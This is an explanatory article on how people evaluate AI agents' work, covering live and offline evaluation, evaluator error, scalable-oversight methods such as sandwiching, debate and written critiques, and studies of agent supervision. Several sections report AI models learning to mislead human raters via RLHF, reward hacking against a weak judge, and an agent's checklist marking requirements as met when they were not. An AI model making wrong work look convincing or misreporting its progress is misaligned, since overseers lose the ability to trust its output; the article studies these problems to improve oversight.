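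But the correlation doesn't measure whether the two methods agree on single attempts, and agents are easier to rank when they differ greatly in ability. The agents that the team tested after introducing the method had success rates up to about 70 percentage points apart. If the agents in the comparison varied as much, a correlation of 0.81 would be weaker evidence that the two methods agree.

The offline method also covers few of the agent's own mistakes. Each attempt starts in a situation that a competent person had reached, so an agent that would have got lost on the way to the candle may start right beside it. The same gap between the states a human reaches and those the learner reaches weakens behaviour cloning. The person who gave the instruction does nothing after the agent takes over, so the method can't test whether the agent would ask a sensible question or hand over an object. The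 DeepMind team warns that agents may act less sensibly when a real conversation departs from the recorded one.

Live evaluation had a different problem, because people gave somewhat easier instructions to less capable agents, which could distort comparisons. Suppose, as an extreme example with invented numbers, that a weak agent succeeds at 80 per cent of easy tasks and 40 per cent of hard ones, while a strong agent succeeds at 90 and 60 per cent. If three-quarters of the weak agent's tasks are easy, its overall success rate is 70 per cent. If only a quarter of the strong agent's tasks are easy, its rate is 67.5 per cent, so it looks worse. The DeepMind team describes the real shift as subtle, so its effect was probably much smaller.

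People who use language models can also disagree with people who judge only the results. *Evaluating Human-Language Model Interaction* (2022) presents HALIE, a framework for studying people and models working together. The researchers used it for conversation, question answering, crossword puzzles, summarising and inventing metaphors. They recorded each exchange as well as its final product, and collected both users' opinions and outside assessments. A model that did better in tests without users did not always do better when people used it.

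Users and outside judges can disagree without either being wrong. A judge may rate a summary highly without knowing that the user had to rewrite half of it. The user knows how much work it took, but may have missed an error that the judge would notice when checking the summary against the original text. A trainer needs the user's answer to learn whether the model saves people effort, and needs someone to check the summaries to learn whether they are accurate.

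### Research ideas before and after the work

Evaluators often have to judge a plan before anyone has tried it. To test how well such judgements hold up, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, had 43 researchers each carry out an idea for a study of language models. Human experts had written 19 of the ideas, and a system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet had generated the other 24. Each researcher was randomly assigned an idea within a topic they knew and was not told its source. They spent an average of 103 hours on the work and each wrote a short paper about it.

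Experts had rated the written ideas in an earlier study. In this one, 58 expert reviewers rated the finished projects, again without knowing who or what had produced the ideas. The table gives the average scores on a scale of 1 to 10.

| | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
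| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

Scores for the AI's ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas on all four measures. The AI's ideas scored higher before anyone carried them out and lower afterwards, although the final difference was not statistically significant when Si and colleagues counted each project once. Claude 3.5 Sonnet dates from 2024, so the scores are weak evidence about the quality of current models' ideas, but they are better evidence about how experts judge untried plans.

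These scores came from reviewers who only read the papers and looked at the code, not from the people who did the work, so both sets of ratings were observational. The reviewers of the finished projects, though, could see what had happened when someone tried the idea. Someone has to carry out a proposal before its consequences become visible, but another person can then judge them.

The reviewers' comments help explain the drop. Before the experiments, reviewers often assumed that a method would succeed, and one wrote that an idea would be exciting "if the experiments show significant improvements". Afterwards, almost all of them considered how well it had performed. They also noticed high computing costs and missing comparisons with older methods, both of which they had mostly overlooked in the written ideas.

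Changes to the plans explain little of the drop. The people running the experiments could adjust the details but not the central method. In six projects based on AI ideas, they replaced a costly evaluation by human judges with an automatic one, which may have made the results less convincing. But when Si and colleagues left these six out, scores for the AI's ideas still fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas.

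The human ideas kept most of their average score, but this doesn't show that experts are good at judging ideas like their own, because an average can stay the same while the scores of individual ideas rise and fall. Si and colleagues found mostly weak correlations between scores before and after the work. Among the AI's ideas, those that had seemed more exciting beforehand tended to seem less exciting afterwards. The experts may have found the AI's ideas harder to judge because the ideas were unfamiliar, or because their wording made weak methods sound promising. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations.

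### Misjudging work after doing it

People can also misjudge work they have done themselves. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tested this with 16 experienced programmers in early 2025 (Becker, Rush and colleagues, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, 2025). The programmers chose 246 real tasks from software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. METR randomly decided, for each task, whether they could use AI tools.

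Before starting, the programmers expected AI to reduce the time they needed by 24 per cent. After finishing, they believed AI had reduced their time by 20 per cent. In fact, tasks took 19 per cent longer when they were allowed to use AI.

They were experts doing familiar work, and they had experienced the consequences of using the tools. But they did each task only once, so they never saw how long it would have taken the other way. Evaluators who take over from a robot also lack this comparison. Hands-on experience can show someone that a program runs or a cup has broken, but it can't by itself show whether another approach would have been faster or safer.

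The slowdown result is out of date. METR began a larger trial with newer tools in August 2025 and described the results in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026). Programmers from the original trial took an estimated 18 per cent less time with AI, and newly recruited ones took 4 per cent less, though both estimates were compatible with no effect. METR thinks the true benefit was probably larger, because some programmers refused to take part or held back tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. The original programmers' mistake about their own speed is still good evidence that people can misjudge the effect of a tool they have just used.

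### The benefits and costs of taking part

Taking part lets an evaluator see the results of an action and test a suspicion, for example by lightly pushing a robot's arm to check whether its grip is firm. It can also make people think harder about advice. Gawron describes an experiment by Kerstholt and Passenier in which maritime students dealt with faults in a ship's systems. One computer system required them to enter readings before it gave its diagnosis, and another did everything automatically. Both gave the same advice, but students took more wrong actions with the automatic one.

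The results on carry-over suggest that evaluators don't have to take part in every case. A trainer could let them drive a robot for a few days and then have them judge videos, which takes less time. But Kessel and Wickens tested people within days of their practice, and the benefit may not last. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, warned that physical skills deteriorate when people don't use them, so an experienced operator may lose their skill after a long time spent monitoring. If they then take over and the system behaves badly, they may not be able to tell whether the system is faulty or their own control is clumsy.

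Carrying out an agent's proposals can take far more time than reviewing them. In the study by Si and colleagues, the 43 projects took about 4,400 hours, while the 181 reviews of them took about 160 hours. Carrying out a proposal can also be dangerous. If an evaluator tests a robot by having it carry a pan of hot oil, the robot could drop the pan, and if they test a software agent's command by running it on the real system, the command could delete a customer's records. A simulator or a copy of the system removes the danger, but it may be least accurate in unusual situations, where the evaluator most needs to learn what would happen.

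People who take part also tend to return to situations they know. A good driver who takes over from a learner soon returns the car to the middle of the lane, and so gets little practice with the states the learner would have reached next. A programmer who takes over from a software agent after 29 turns may discard its work and start again. The programmer may then learn that the bug can be fixed, but not whether the agent's last step was sensible in the situation it faced.

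The DeepMind team's replay method could help with this if it started from the agent's own runs instead of recordings of people. The computer would restore a state that the agent had reached by mistake, let the evaluator try several actions from there, then restore it again so the evaluator could judge what the agent did. The method requires returning to exactly the same state, which the team considers probably impractical outside simulation. A software agent's files and command history are much easier to restore than a half-folded towel, as long as its commands haven't changed anything outside the copied system.

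## Judging AI work that goes beyond the evaluator's knowledge

Seeing the outcome of an agent's work helps an evaluator only if they can tell whether that outcome is good. AI agents now write software, do physics calculations and prove theorems, sometimes by methods that the people checking them don't know. An evaluator who can't follow a method may reject good results because the method looks odd, or approve bad ones because they see nothing wrong. If an agent's training rewards approval, both mistakes change what it learns.

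### How evaluators' errors steer training

Suppose that a method gives the right result in a share p of cases. Evaluators accept a share a of its right results and a share f of its wrong ones, so f is the rate of false acceptance and 1 − a is the rate of false rejection. Overall, they accept

acceptance = p × a + (1 − p) × f.

The table uses invented numbers to compare a familiar method with two unfamiliar ones.

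| Method and evaluators | Right results (p) | Right results accepted (a) | Wrong results accepted (f) | Accepted overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar method | 70% | 95% | 10% | 69.5% |
| Better unfamiliar method, wary evaluators | 90% | 60% | 40% | 58% |
| Worse unfamiliar method, credulous evaluators | 30% | 90% | 80% | 83% |

An agent that learns from approval will drop a better but unfamiliar method if its evaluators are wary, and adopt a worse one if they are credulous. More judgements of the same kind don't help, because the error is systematic. Wary evaluators would accept an unfamiliar method only 60 per cent of the time even if it always worked, which is less often than they accept the familiar one. Credulous evaluators would accept an unfamiliar method 80 per cent of the time even if it never worked.

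These errors also weaken the incentive to improve. Each extra percentage point of right results raises acceptance by a − f points, which is 0.85 for the familiar method, 0.2 with the wary evaluators and 0.1 with the credulous ones. With the credulous evaluators, an agent using the worse method gains only 1 point of acceptance by raising its share of right results from 30 to 40 per cent. It gains 7 points by making its wrong results convincing enough that evaluators accept 90 per cent of them instead of 80.

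A trainer who knew a and f could correct for them by rearranging the formula:

p = (acceptance − f) / (a − f).

But a trainer who used the rates from familiar work would conclude that the better method is right 56 per cent of the time and the worse one 86 per cent. Measuring the correct rates requires unfamiliar results that someone has already checked. Even with the correct rates, an error of 3 points in the credulous evaluators' acceptance rate changes the estimate of p by 30 points.

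### Other causes of wrong judgements

Evaluators can misjudge work for reasons other than unfamiliarity. Suppose an accountant has to check an AI agent's calculation of a company's tax bill. The work is unfamiliar if it depends on foreign tax law the accountant has never studied. It is difficult if the accountant knows the law but the calculation has so many connected steps that any expert would sometimes make a mistake. The accountant may also have only ten minutes for a check that takes two hours, or may not have the invoices.

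Extra time would help an accountant who was rushed, and the invoices would help one who lacked information. If the problem was unfamiliarity with a country's law, an equally able colleague who knew that law would do much better with the same documents in the same time. Few studies make this last comparison, and some of the best-known results come from people who had too little time.

### Right answers marked wrong

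Even leading experts can mark a right answer wrong. For *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026), specialists in theoretical physics contributed 50 unpublished problems with answers that software could check. A typical problem takes a world expert about a day or less, and experts in neighbouring fields considerably longer. With web access, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of the 50 problems. The researchers had at first marked several more of its answers wrong, but when they consulted the specialists, they learned that the original solutions contained subtle errors. In every such case, Astra's answer agreed with the corrected solution.

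The specialists knew the methods, and many had adapted their problems from their own recent papers, so their mistakes reflect difficulty more than unfamiliarity. In training, a mistake in an answer key would be systematic. The software would compare every attempt with the same wrong number, and an agent could earn the reward only by repeating the specialist's error. Chandra and colleagues found these errors because Astra disagreed with the key, and nobody would have had a reason to check if Astra had made the same mistake as the specialist.

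Unfamiliarity would matter more if a physicist from another field had to check the work. One problem was a four-dimensional version of a published five-dimensional calculation. Two weaker agents used the published formulas without adapting them, which an expert would notice at once. Someone new to the subject might find the formulas in the right paper and approve the answer.

In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026), physicists audited six widely used sets of test questions, each working in their own subfield. They separated real mistakes by the AI from wrong answer keys, unclear questions and faulty marking. In the three sets drawn from public sources, they looked at 152 questions that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had apparently failed every time, and found real mistakes by the model on only four. On many of the others, the marking software hadn't recognised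 equivalent formulas, such as P/(3√6) and √6P/18, so those cases aren't evidence about human judgement.

A set of 50 expert-written questions about the theory of solids and liquids is better evidence about human error. The auditors corrected the question or the answer in 29 cases and dropped one question. GPT-5.6 Sol's score then rose from 61.0 to 87.2 per cent under the same marking procedure. On another expert-written set, its score rose from 47.3 to 78.7 per cent, but the number of questions fell from 202 to 116. That is about 95 right answers before the audit and 91 after, so the rise came from removing questions.

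Each wrong key also began as a false acceptance, since its author had approved a wrong solution. A wrong key can lead to more false acceptances when an agent makes the same mistake. In four of the six sets, the audit can't show how often this happened, because the auditors checked only questions that GPT-5.6 Sol appeared to have failed.

Professional Go players encountered an unfamiliar idea in March 2016, when DeepMind's program AlphaGo played Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. On move 37 of the second game, AlphaGo placed a stone in a largely open area on the right of the board. One English-language commentator said he had thought it was a mistake. The other, Michael Redmond, a professional of the highest rank, first suspected that someone had relayed the move incorrectly, according to *Stonefight at the Goke Corral*, a University at Buffalo page. AlphaGo won the game. The Future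 of Life Institute's *the human dethroning continues* reports that many commentators had suspected AlphaGo's surprising moves were errors, but that these moves later gave it an advantage.

These were first reactions during a live broadcast. The commentators could see the whole board, so they weren't missing information, but they had little time, and the position would have been difficult even for someone used to such moves. The example is also famous because the odd move turned out well. Google's *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge* (2016) records that AlphaGo's move 79 in the fourth game was a mistake, so a commentator who had learned from move 37 to admire every strange move would have been wrong two games later.

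Surprise can also come from expectations about the player. Reviewing the first game for the American Go Association, Redmond said one move clearly surprised Lee, although Redmond had expected it himself. Redmond thought Lee might have overlooked it because he underestimated AlphaGo and didn't treat it like a top human player.

The commentators' doubts about move 37 did not affect AlphaGo's training, because it had improved by playing against itself, with wins and losses as the reward. If the reward had been the commentators' immediate approval, training would have discouraged the move. Many tasks have no final score to show whether the evaluator or the AI was right.

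People may also reject work because of who they think produced it. Iannone, Camporese and colleagues (2026), in *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches*, asked 111 master's students and 14 professionals to choose between two fixes, both written by language models, for each of four security flaws. After each choice, the researchers falsely told participants that a human had written one of the two and let them choose again.

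Most participants ignored this information, but there were signs that people tended to switch to the fix they believed a human had written. The fixes and the evidence about them had not changed, so neither difficulty nor an unfamiliar method can explain the switches people made because of the label. But switching wasn't necessarily a mistake, since both fixes had passed the relevant tests and either might have been good.

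### Wrong answers that look right

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) reported in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* that training a model to please people can make its mistakes harder to spot. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model to give answers that people rate highly. Collecting a human rating for every answer would cost too much, so the training usually relies on a *reward model*, software that predicts the ratings.

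The researchers trained small language models on two tasks. In one, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote short programs. Thirty-five people had three minutes to judge each answer about a passage, and ten students experienced in programming had ten minutes for each program. The table shows how often these people accepted wrong answers, counting only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

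| Task and source of the reward | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
|---|---|---|
| Passages, ratings from the same kind of task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Passages, general ratings of chatbots | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, a stand-in for human checks | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Overall approval rose by 6 to 14 points, while the share of right answers hardly changed. The students spent slightly longer on programs written after training and tried slightly more tests on them, so lack of effort doesn't explain this result.

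For the programs, the model was rewarded for passing the two simplest tests available, because students in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests. Before training, wrong programs usually failed the first test a student wrote, but after training they could pass all of the student's tests. The programs also became harder to read, so students relied more on their tests. Training had raised f, the rate of false acceptance, much as in the worked example.

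But the experiment doesn't show that unfamiliarity caused the errors. The evaluators had three minutes, while the passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (pieces of words), or very roughly 3,700 words, and would take about 15 minutes to read at 250 words a minute. Wen and colleagues also chose people with suitable experience and did not compare evaluators of different ability.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later raised doubts about the training itself in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They found that the reward model for the passage questions never received the passage. The model in training received only the beginning, which in 86 to 88 per cent of cases didn't contain enough information to answer the question. It therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, though it could still learn to sound correct. In the programming task, the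 software had cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions.

Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with general chatbot ratings, but used a newer model and gave both models the full passage. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent, whereas in the original study it had stayed at around 50. The passage let the reward model distinguish right answers from wrong ones, which increased a − f in the formula and made accuracy more worthwhile.

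When they cut the text again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance and no longer fell as the reward rose, so the missing text was probably not the only cause of the original result. They tested only one of the three versions. They did not repeat the human evaluation, so the original finding that people accepted more wrong answers still stands, but it is weaker evidence about what ordinary training does, because the training rewarded arguments that nobody had compared with the passage.

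Experts can judge AI work too favourably even when the AI was not trained to win their approval. In the study by Si and colleagues, for example, reviewers overrated an AI's research ideas before anyone had tried them.

### How often people catch a software agent's mistakes

Recent studies of people supervising software agents have counted the errors they missed. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of a web-browsing agent, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. One task in the first study was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six of them, the agent couldn't find the price of a child's ticket and estimated it. Only three of the six people noticed, and none of those three found the correct answer.

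In the second study, participants judged finished answers using three displays. They caught 39 per cent of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52 per cent with a short summary linked to evidence, and 65 per cent with a checklist of requirements and assumptions. With each display, they judged at least 83 per cent of the right answers correctly. They judged different answers with each display, so differences between the tasks may explain some of the gap.

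The third study compared the agent's ordinary record of its steps with an improved version of the checklist. Overall accuracy was 73 per cent with the record and 77 per cent with the checklist, a difference too small to mean much with 12 people. Participants who spotted a wrong answer did so faster with the checklist. But those who accepted a wrong answer were more confident in it with the checklist (4.8 on a scale from 1 to 7) than with the record (3.6). The checklist came from the agent's own account, so it could show a tick next to a requirement that the agent had wrongly reported as met.

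Comparing ticket prices is familiar work, so these figures show what people miss in tasks they understand. The reasons participants gave are more relevant to unfamiliar work. Those who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's steps seemed reasonable, and one added that they might have followed a similar process. Another said that a path unlike their own would make them check more closely. An agent that learned from such people's approval might therefore get the most approval by making its work look like what they would have done.

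Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, tested 36 people who used a coding agent to write short programs. In some tasks, the researchers planted a defect that the built-in checks didn't catch. They warned participants that the checks covered only basic functions. Participants could read the requirements and the code, run their own tests and decide when they had finished. They fixed 28 of 71 hidden defects (39 per cent). In 79 per cent of the cases they missed, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5.

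Few of these failures came from not checking at all. The number of cases shrank at each stage:

1. In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did at least one check beyond the compulsory one.
2. In 40, they examined a risk connected with what the program was supposed to do.
3. In 35, this produced evidence that revealed the defect.
4. In 30, they recognised what the evidence meant, and in 26 of these they fixed the defect. Participants fixed two more defects in other ways.

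In one task, for example, the program was supposed to add up a customer's charges but ignored refunds. Running the supplied example again would not reveal the error, but an evaluator could find it by entering a charge and a refund of the same size, which should total zero. The evaluator has to know enough about billing to think of that test, and then realise that a total above zero is wrong.

Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't. This doesn't prove that more time would have helped the others, since fixing a defect also takes time. An obvious failure seemed to make people more careful, but perhaps only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came straight after a task with a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a defect-free task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people.

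Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026) studied more open-ended work in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*. They asked 20 professionals with varying skill in data science to use the same agent to build a model that predicts which employees will leave a company. As noted in the instructions, the data didn't record who had left. Without intervention, the agent tended to invent the missing information from the same data that it then used for its predictions. For example, if it counts everyone with few meetings as having left, it can "predict" departures almost perfectly from the number of meetings, an impressive-looking result that gives no information about who actually leaves.

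Fifteen participants produced a trained model, and 11 of these models had this flaw. Experts more often broke the problem into parts and questioned the agent's work, but they completed less of the task. Participants had 30 minutes for an assignment that the company had given job applicants several days to do without AI. The study therefore shows how people of different skill worked under time pressure, but not how many flaws the experts would have found with enough time.

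These experiments mostly tested how people check work that an agent has already done. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar and Passi (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers and found that they also set controls in advance, plan the work with the agent and monitor it as it runs. Such supervision could prevent some mistakes that reviewers would later miss, but interviews can't show how many.

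### Learning to judge unfamiliar work

The study by Dissanayake and colleagues comes closest to showing how knowledge helps people supervise an AI agent. Beginners fixed 17 per cent of the hidden defects, intermediate programmers 39 per cent and advanced programmers 57 per cent. Everyone had access to the same information and no one had a tight deadline, so missing information and lack of time are unlikely to explain the differences. People who often used AI agents did no better than those who rarely did, which suggests that knowing the programming language mattered more than experience with agents.

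However, participants rated their own skill, and there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Advanced programmers are also better at difficult problems in general, so the comparison doesn't fully separate unfamiliarity from difficulty. Success rates varied even more by defect than by skill, ranging from 8 to 75 per cent across tasks. A cleaner test would use equally skilled people with different specialities, as in the experiments on chess openings, and have each person judge work from both.

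Another way to isolate the effect of unfamiliarity is to teach people the unfamiliar method and see whether they improve. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, did this with AlphaZero, a program that learned chess only by playing itself and became stronger than any human. They developed a way to extract new chess concepts from the program and chose positions that illustrated them. Four top grandmasters studied these concepts and got better at solving such positions.

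The grandmasters could see the whole board before and after the lessons, so missing information can't explain the improvement. Practice at this kind of test might explain part of it. The study involved only four people, all among the best in the world, and it measured whether they could solve positions themselves rather than judge someone else's moves. Even so, it is evidence that people can sometimes understand what a stronger system has discovered. If the commentators on move 37 had studied similar moves beforehand, they might have recognised its point much sooner.

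Ordinary evaluators may also improve with feedback. In the experiment with the coding agent, participants saw the results for their first three programs before they started the next three. They fixed 28 per cent of hidden defects in the first round and 51 per cent in the second. In the second round they did extra checks about as often, but recognised more of the defects. Some of this improvement may have come from getting used to the tasks, or from learning that the researchers had planted defects.

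In both studies, the learners had a reliable source of right answers. The researchers knew which programs had defects, and AlphaZero had proved its strength by winning games. An evaluator who learns an unfamiliar method only from the agent they are meant to check has no such source, and may learn the agent's mistakes along with its discoveries. Researchers are trying to give evaluators more reliable help through debates between AI systems, written critiques and computer-checked proofs.

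## Helping evaluators with cases they cannot judge alone

Evaluators who can't judge an agent's work alone can get help, often from another AI system. Good help either gives them the experience they lack, for example by showing what happens when a robot lifts a wet cup, or makes that experience unnecessary, as when a computer checks a long calculation. If the help only makes evaluators more confident, they will approve work they would otherwise have questioned.

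### Testing help on questions with known answers

If nobody knows the right answer to a question, researchers can't tell whether help improved people's answers. *Sandwiching*, a test design that Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021, avoids this problem by using tasks that experts can do but the evaluators can't. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, describe how it works:

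1. Researchers choose a task on which an AI model is more capable than the non-experts but less capable than the experts.
2. The non-experts supervise the model, using the kind of help under test. They may not consult the experts.
3. When the non-experts are satisfied with the results, the experts score them.

Bowman and colleagues tried the simplest kind of help, a chat with the model, and used stored answers instead of experts. One group answered exam questions from many subjects, some specialised. Another had five minutes per question about a story of roughly 5,000 words, too little time to read it.

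| | Exam questions | Story questions |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers, people alone | 57% | 49% |
| Right answers, model alone (best result) | 66% | 67% |
| Right answers, people with the model | 75% | 77% |
| Average confidence, people alone | 54% | 38% |
| Average confidence, people with the model | 80% | 75% |

People working with the model did better than the people or the model did alone. On the exam questions, they asked the model the same question in separate conversations and looked for contradictions. On the story questions, they asked it for quotations and looked them up.

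Confidence rose more than accuracy in both groups. On the story questions, people were far too unsure without the model, but with it their confidence roughly matched their accuracy. On the exam questions, they went from slightly underconfident to slightly overconfident, probably because they could check a quotation against the story but not a fact from a subject they had never studied. Some participants accepted false claims because the model made them sound plausible. When the combined vote on an exam question gave an answer about 99 per cent confidence, that answer was right only 81 per cent of the time.

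These results come from four people in each group. The researchers left out the best performer from each because those two did better alone than the model did. Participants also saw the right answer after every question, so they could see which ways of questioning the model worked. Evaluators of unfamiliar work don't get that feedback.

More elaborate help is not always better. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports two studies in which people with extra assistance did no better overall than people who only chatted with a model. In the second study, the help included AI-written research guidelines, many of which experts judged unhelpful. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) applies sandwiching to software requests. A user who can't fully specify or check a program works with a strong model, and an expert scores the result.

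Sandwiching always needs an expert to do the scoring. It can show that a kind of help works for people who know less than today's experts, but it can only suggest how that help would work on tasks no expert understands.

### Debate between two AI systems

In a debate, two equally capable AI systems defend different answers to a question and attack each other's arguments. A person who knows less than either of them picks the winner. The method, proposed in 2018, depends on lies being harder to defend than to expose. If they are, training AI systems to win debates also trains them to give true answers.

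The first clear success with human judges also used human debaters. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) recruited 19 people, 12 of them from a university debating team, to argue about science-fiction stories that the judge had not read. Debaters could show the judge short quotations, which the software marked as genuine. After each round, the judge stated how likely each of the two answers was and decided whether to continue. In a comparison test, the judge questioned a single adviser, who argued for the wrong answer half the time.

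Judges were right 84 per cent of the time with debate and 74 per cent with the single adviser. The researchers also gave each judge a score,

score = log₂(p) − 0.05t,

where p is the probability the judge finally gave to the right answer and t is the number of times they prolonged the discussion. A judge who says 50 per cent at the start and stops scores −1. Judges averaged −0.89 with debate and −1.24 with the single human adviser. By this measure, which punishes confident mistakes heavily, they would have done better to ignore the adviser and guess.

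The comparison favours debate because the adviser argued for the wrong answer half the time, and few real advisers are wrong that often. Human advisers who argued for the wrong answer deceived the judge in 40 per cent of cases, so the overall figure of 74 per cent implies that judges were right about 88 per cent of the time when the adviser was right. If an adviser were right 90 per cent of the time and judges reacted in the same way, the judges would be right about 85 per cent of the time, as often as with debate. Judges who always believed that adviser would be right 90 per cent of the time. Michael and colleagues intended the comparison as a worst case, in which the adviser may be trying to mislead.

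In one experiment that used GPT-4 as both debater and single adviser, debate had no advantage. The model often repeated quotations and argued poorly for wrong answers. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, got better results by generating up to 16 versions of each argument and choosing the most persuasive. Human judges were right 88 per cent of the time with debate, 78 per cent with a single adviser and 60 per cent without help. In tests with AI judges, more persuasive debaters led to more accurate verdicts, while more persuasive single advisers led to less accurate ones.

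In both studies, the judges lacked information rather than experience. They would have understood the story if they had read it, and genuine quotations gave them the parts they needed. Khan and colleagues warn that without such quotations, a debater with the wrong answer could invent a different story. Later studies tested people on subjects they knew little about or had strong opinions on. Every question had two possible answers, so someone guessing would be right half the time.

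| Study | What the judges lacked | Single adviser | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues, human debaters | The story | 74% right | 84% right |
| Michael and colleagues, AI debaters | The story | 80% right | 78% right |
| Khan and colleagues | The story | 78% right | 88% right |
| Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* | Expert knowledge of COVID-19 | From 61% to 60% | From 63% to 70% |
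| Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* | Knowledge of a scientific or technical subject | From 51% to 49% | From 41% to 58% |

Debate helped in both later studies, though by a smaller amount. The judges in Carro and colleagues' study started below 50 per cent because the researchers made sure about half of them held a mistaken belief about the subject. After the debate, they did only 8 points better than guessing. The debates were short and included no verified quotations, so unfamiliarity is not the only possible reason for the low figure.

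Carro and colleagues also tested whether people could use what they learned from a debate to answer related questions. For example, someone who thought that supersonic airliners had never existed might read a debate about American policy towards them in the 1970s, then answer a question about an accident in 2000. Judges answered 58 per cent of the related questions correctly, with an uncertainty range of 49 to 67 per cent, so the debates may have taught them something general or nothing at all.

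A single adviser can raise confidence without improving accuracy. Rahman and colleagues recruited 68 people as judges, half with mainstream views on COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. When judges started with the right answer and the adviser argued for the wrong one, about half changed their minds. Among judges with mainstream views who stayed wrong throughout, confidence rose by 20 points with an adviser and 10 with debate.

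The researchers summarised this with the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between a person's stated confidence and the outcome, counted as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50 per cent scores 0.25. Judges scored 0.231 with debate and 0.335 with an adviser, so their stated confidence scored slightly better than a constant 50 per cent after a debate and worse after advice.

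Debate can also reward style. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), 369 people judged debates about detective stories. Rhetorical tricks, such as unnecessary jargon, moved verdicts towards the side that used them by an average of 8.6 percentage points, whether or not that side was right. The effect may be smaller in typical debates because the researchers kept only versions that swayed at least one AI judge, although a debater trained to win would also look for such tricks.

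For evaluators of robots, a recorded trial could serve as evidence, as a genuine quotation does. If two systems disagree about whether a wet cup will slip, one of them could show the evaluator recordings of 25 lifts. The evaluator would then see some of what they had never experienced, instead of having to decide which system sounded more convincing.

### Written critiques

A critique, in which one AI system lists the faults in another's work, is a form of help that takes fewer resources. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese et al., 2024) presents CriticGPT, an OpenAI model trained to write critiques that people rate highly. For its training, contractors inserted bugs into programs written by ChatGPT and described them. On programs with natural errors, people preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 63 per cent of the time, but it also reported bugs that didn't exist. People working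 with it found about as many real bugs as it did alone and reported fewer imaginary ones.

The contractors could read the code, so they could check each complaint. Such checking proved important in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, 2026), which used AI systems as judges of code and logic problems. One critique gave most of the benefit of a full debate, but it helped only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of trusting them. A person faced with an unfamiliar method may be unable to check those claims.

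Critics can also miss the kind of fault that an inexperienced person would miss. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best AI system found 71, the worst found 30, and all the systems together found 93. The seven that every system missed were all omissions, where Litvak had deleted information. A reader has to know what ought to be there to notice an omission. Litvak did not count false alarms, so a system that found more errors may also have raised more groundless objections.

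Experts don't reliably correct AI assessments. In *EduPanel* (2026), researchers planted errors in some of an AI system's assessments of teaching videos, and experts then checked the assessments. The experts caught 44 per cent of the errors and objected to 10 per cent of the correct assessments. They revised their own ratings in 21 per cent of cases with a planted error and 17 per cent without one, so spotting a bad assessment often didn't change their judgement.

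If every evaluator reads the same critique, their judgements may also become less independent. In a very small test in *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), four people who had read the same AI-written critique rated a paper 5, 5, 5 and 6. Its original ratings were 3, 6, 6 and 8. The critique could have settled some real disagreements or just led everyone to the same opinion. A trainer who relies on a majority vote needs to know which, because voting cancels out only independent errors.

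Critiques can also keep a model from learning to make wrong answers convincing, the problem that Wen and colleagues studied. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested this in mathematics in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, using a weaker AI model as judge. They trained one model both to solve problems and to criticise solutions. If the judge accepted a solution in six of eight votes, the reward was 0.75 for the solver and 0.25 for the critic.

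Without a critic, the judge approved more and more solutions while the share of correct ones fell. Adding a critic kept the judge's accuracy roughly steady for much longer. The solver's best accuracy was 74.7 per cent with a critic, 72.6 per cent without one, and 77.3 per cent when the reward came from known answers.

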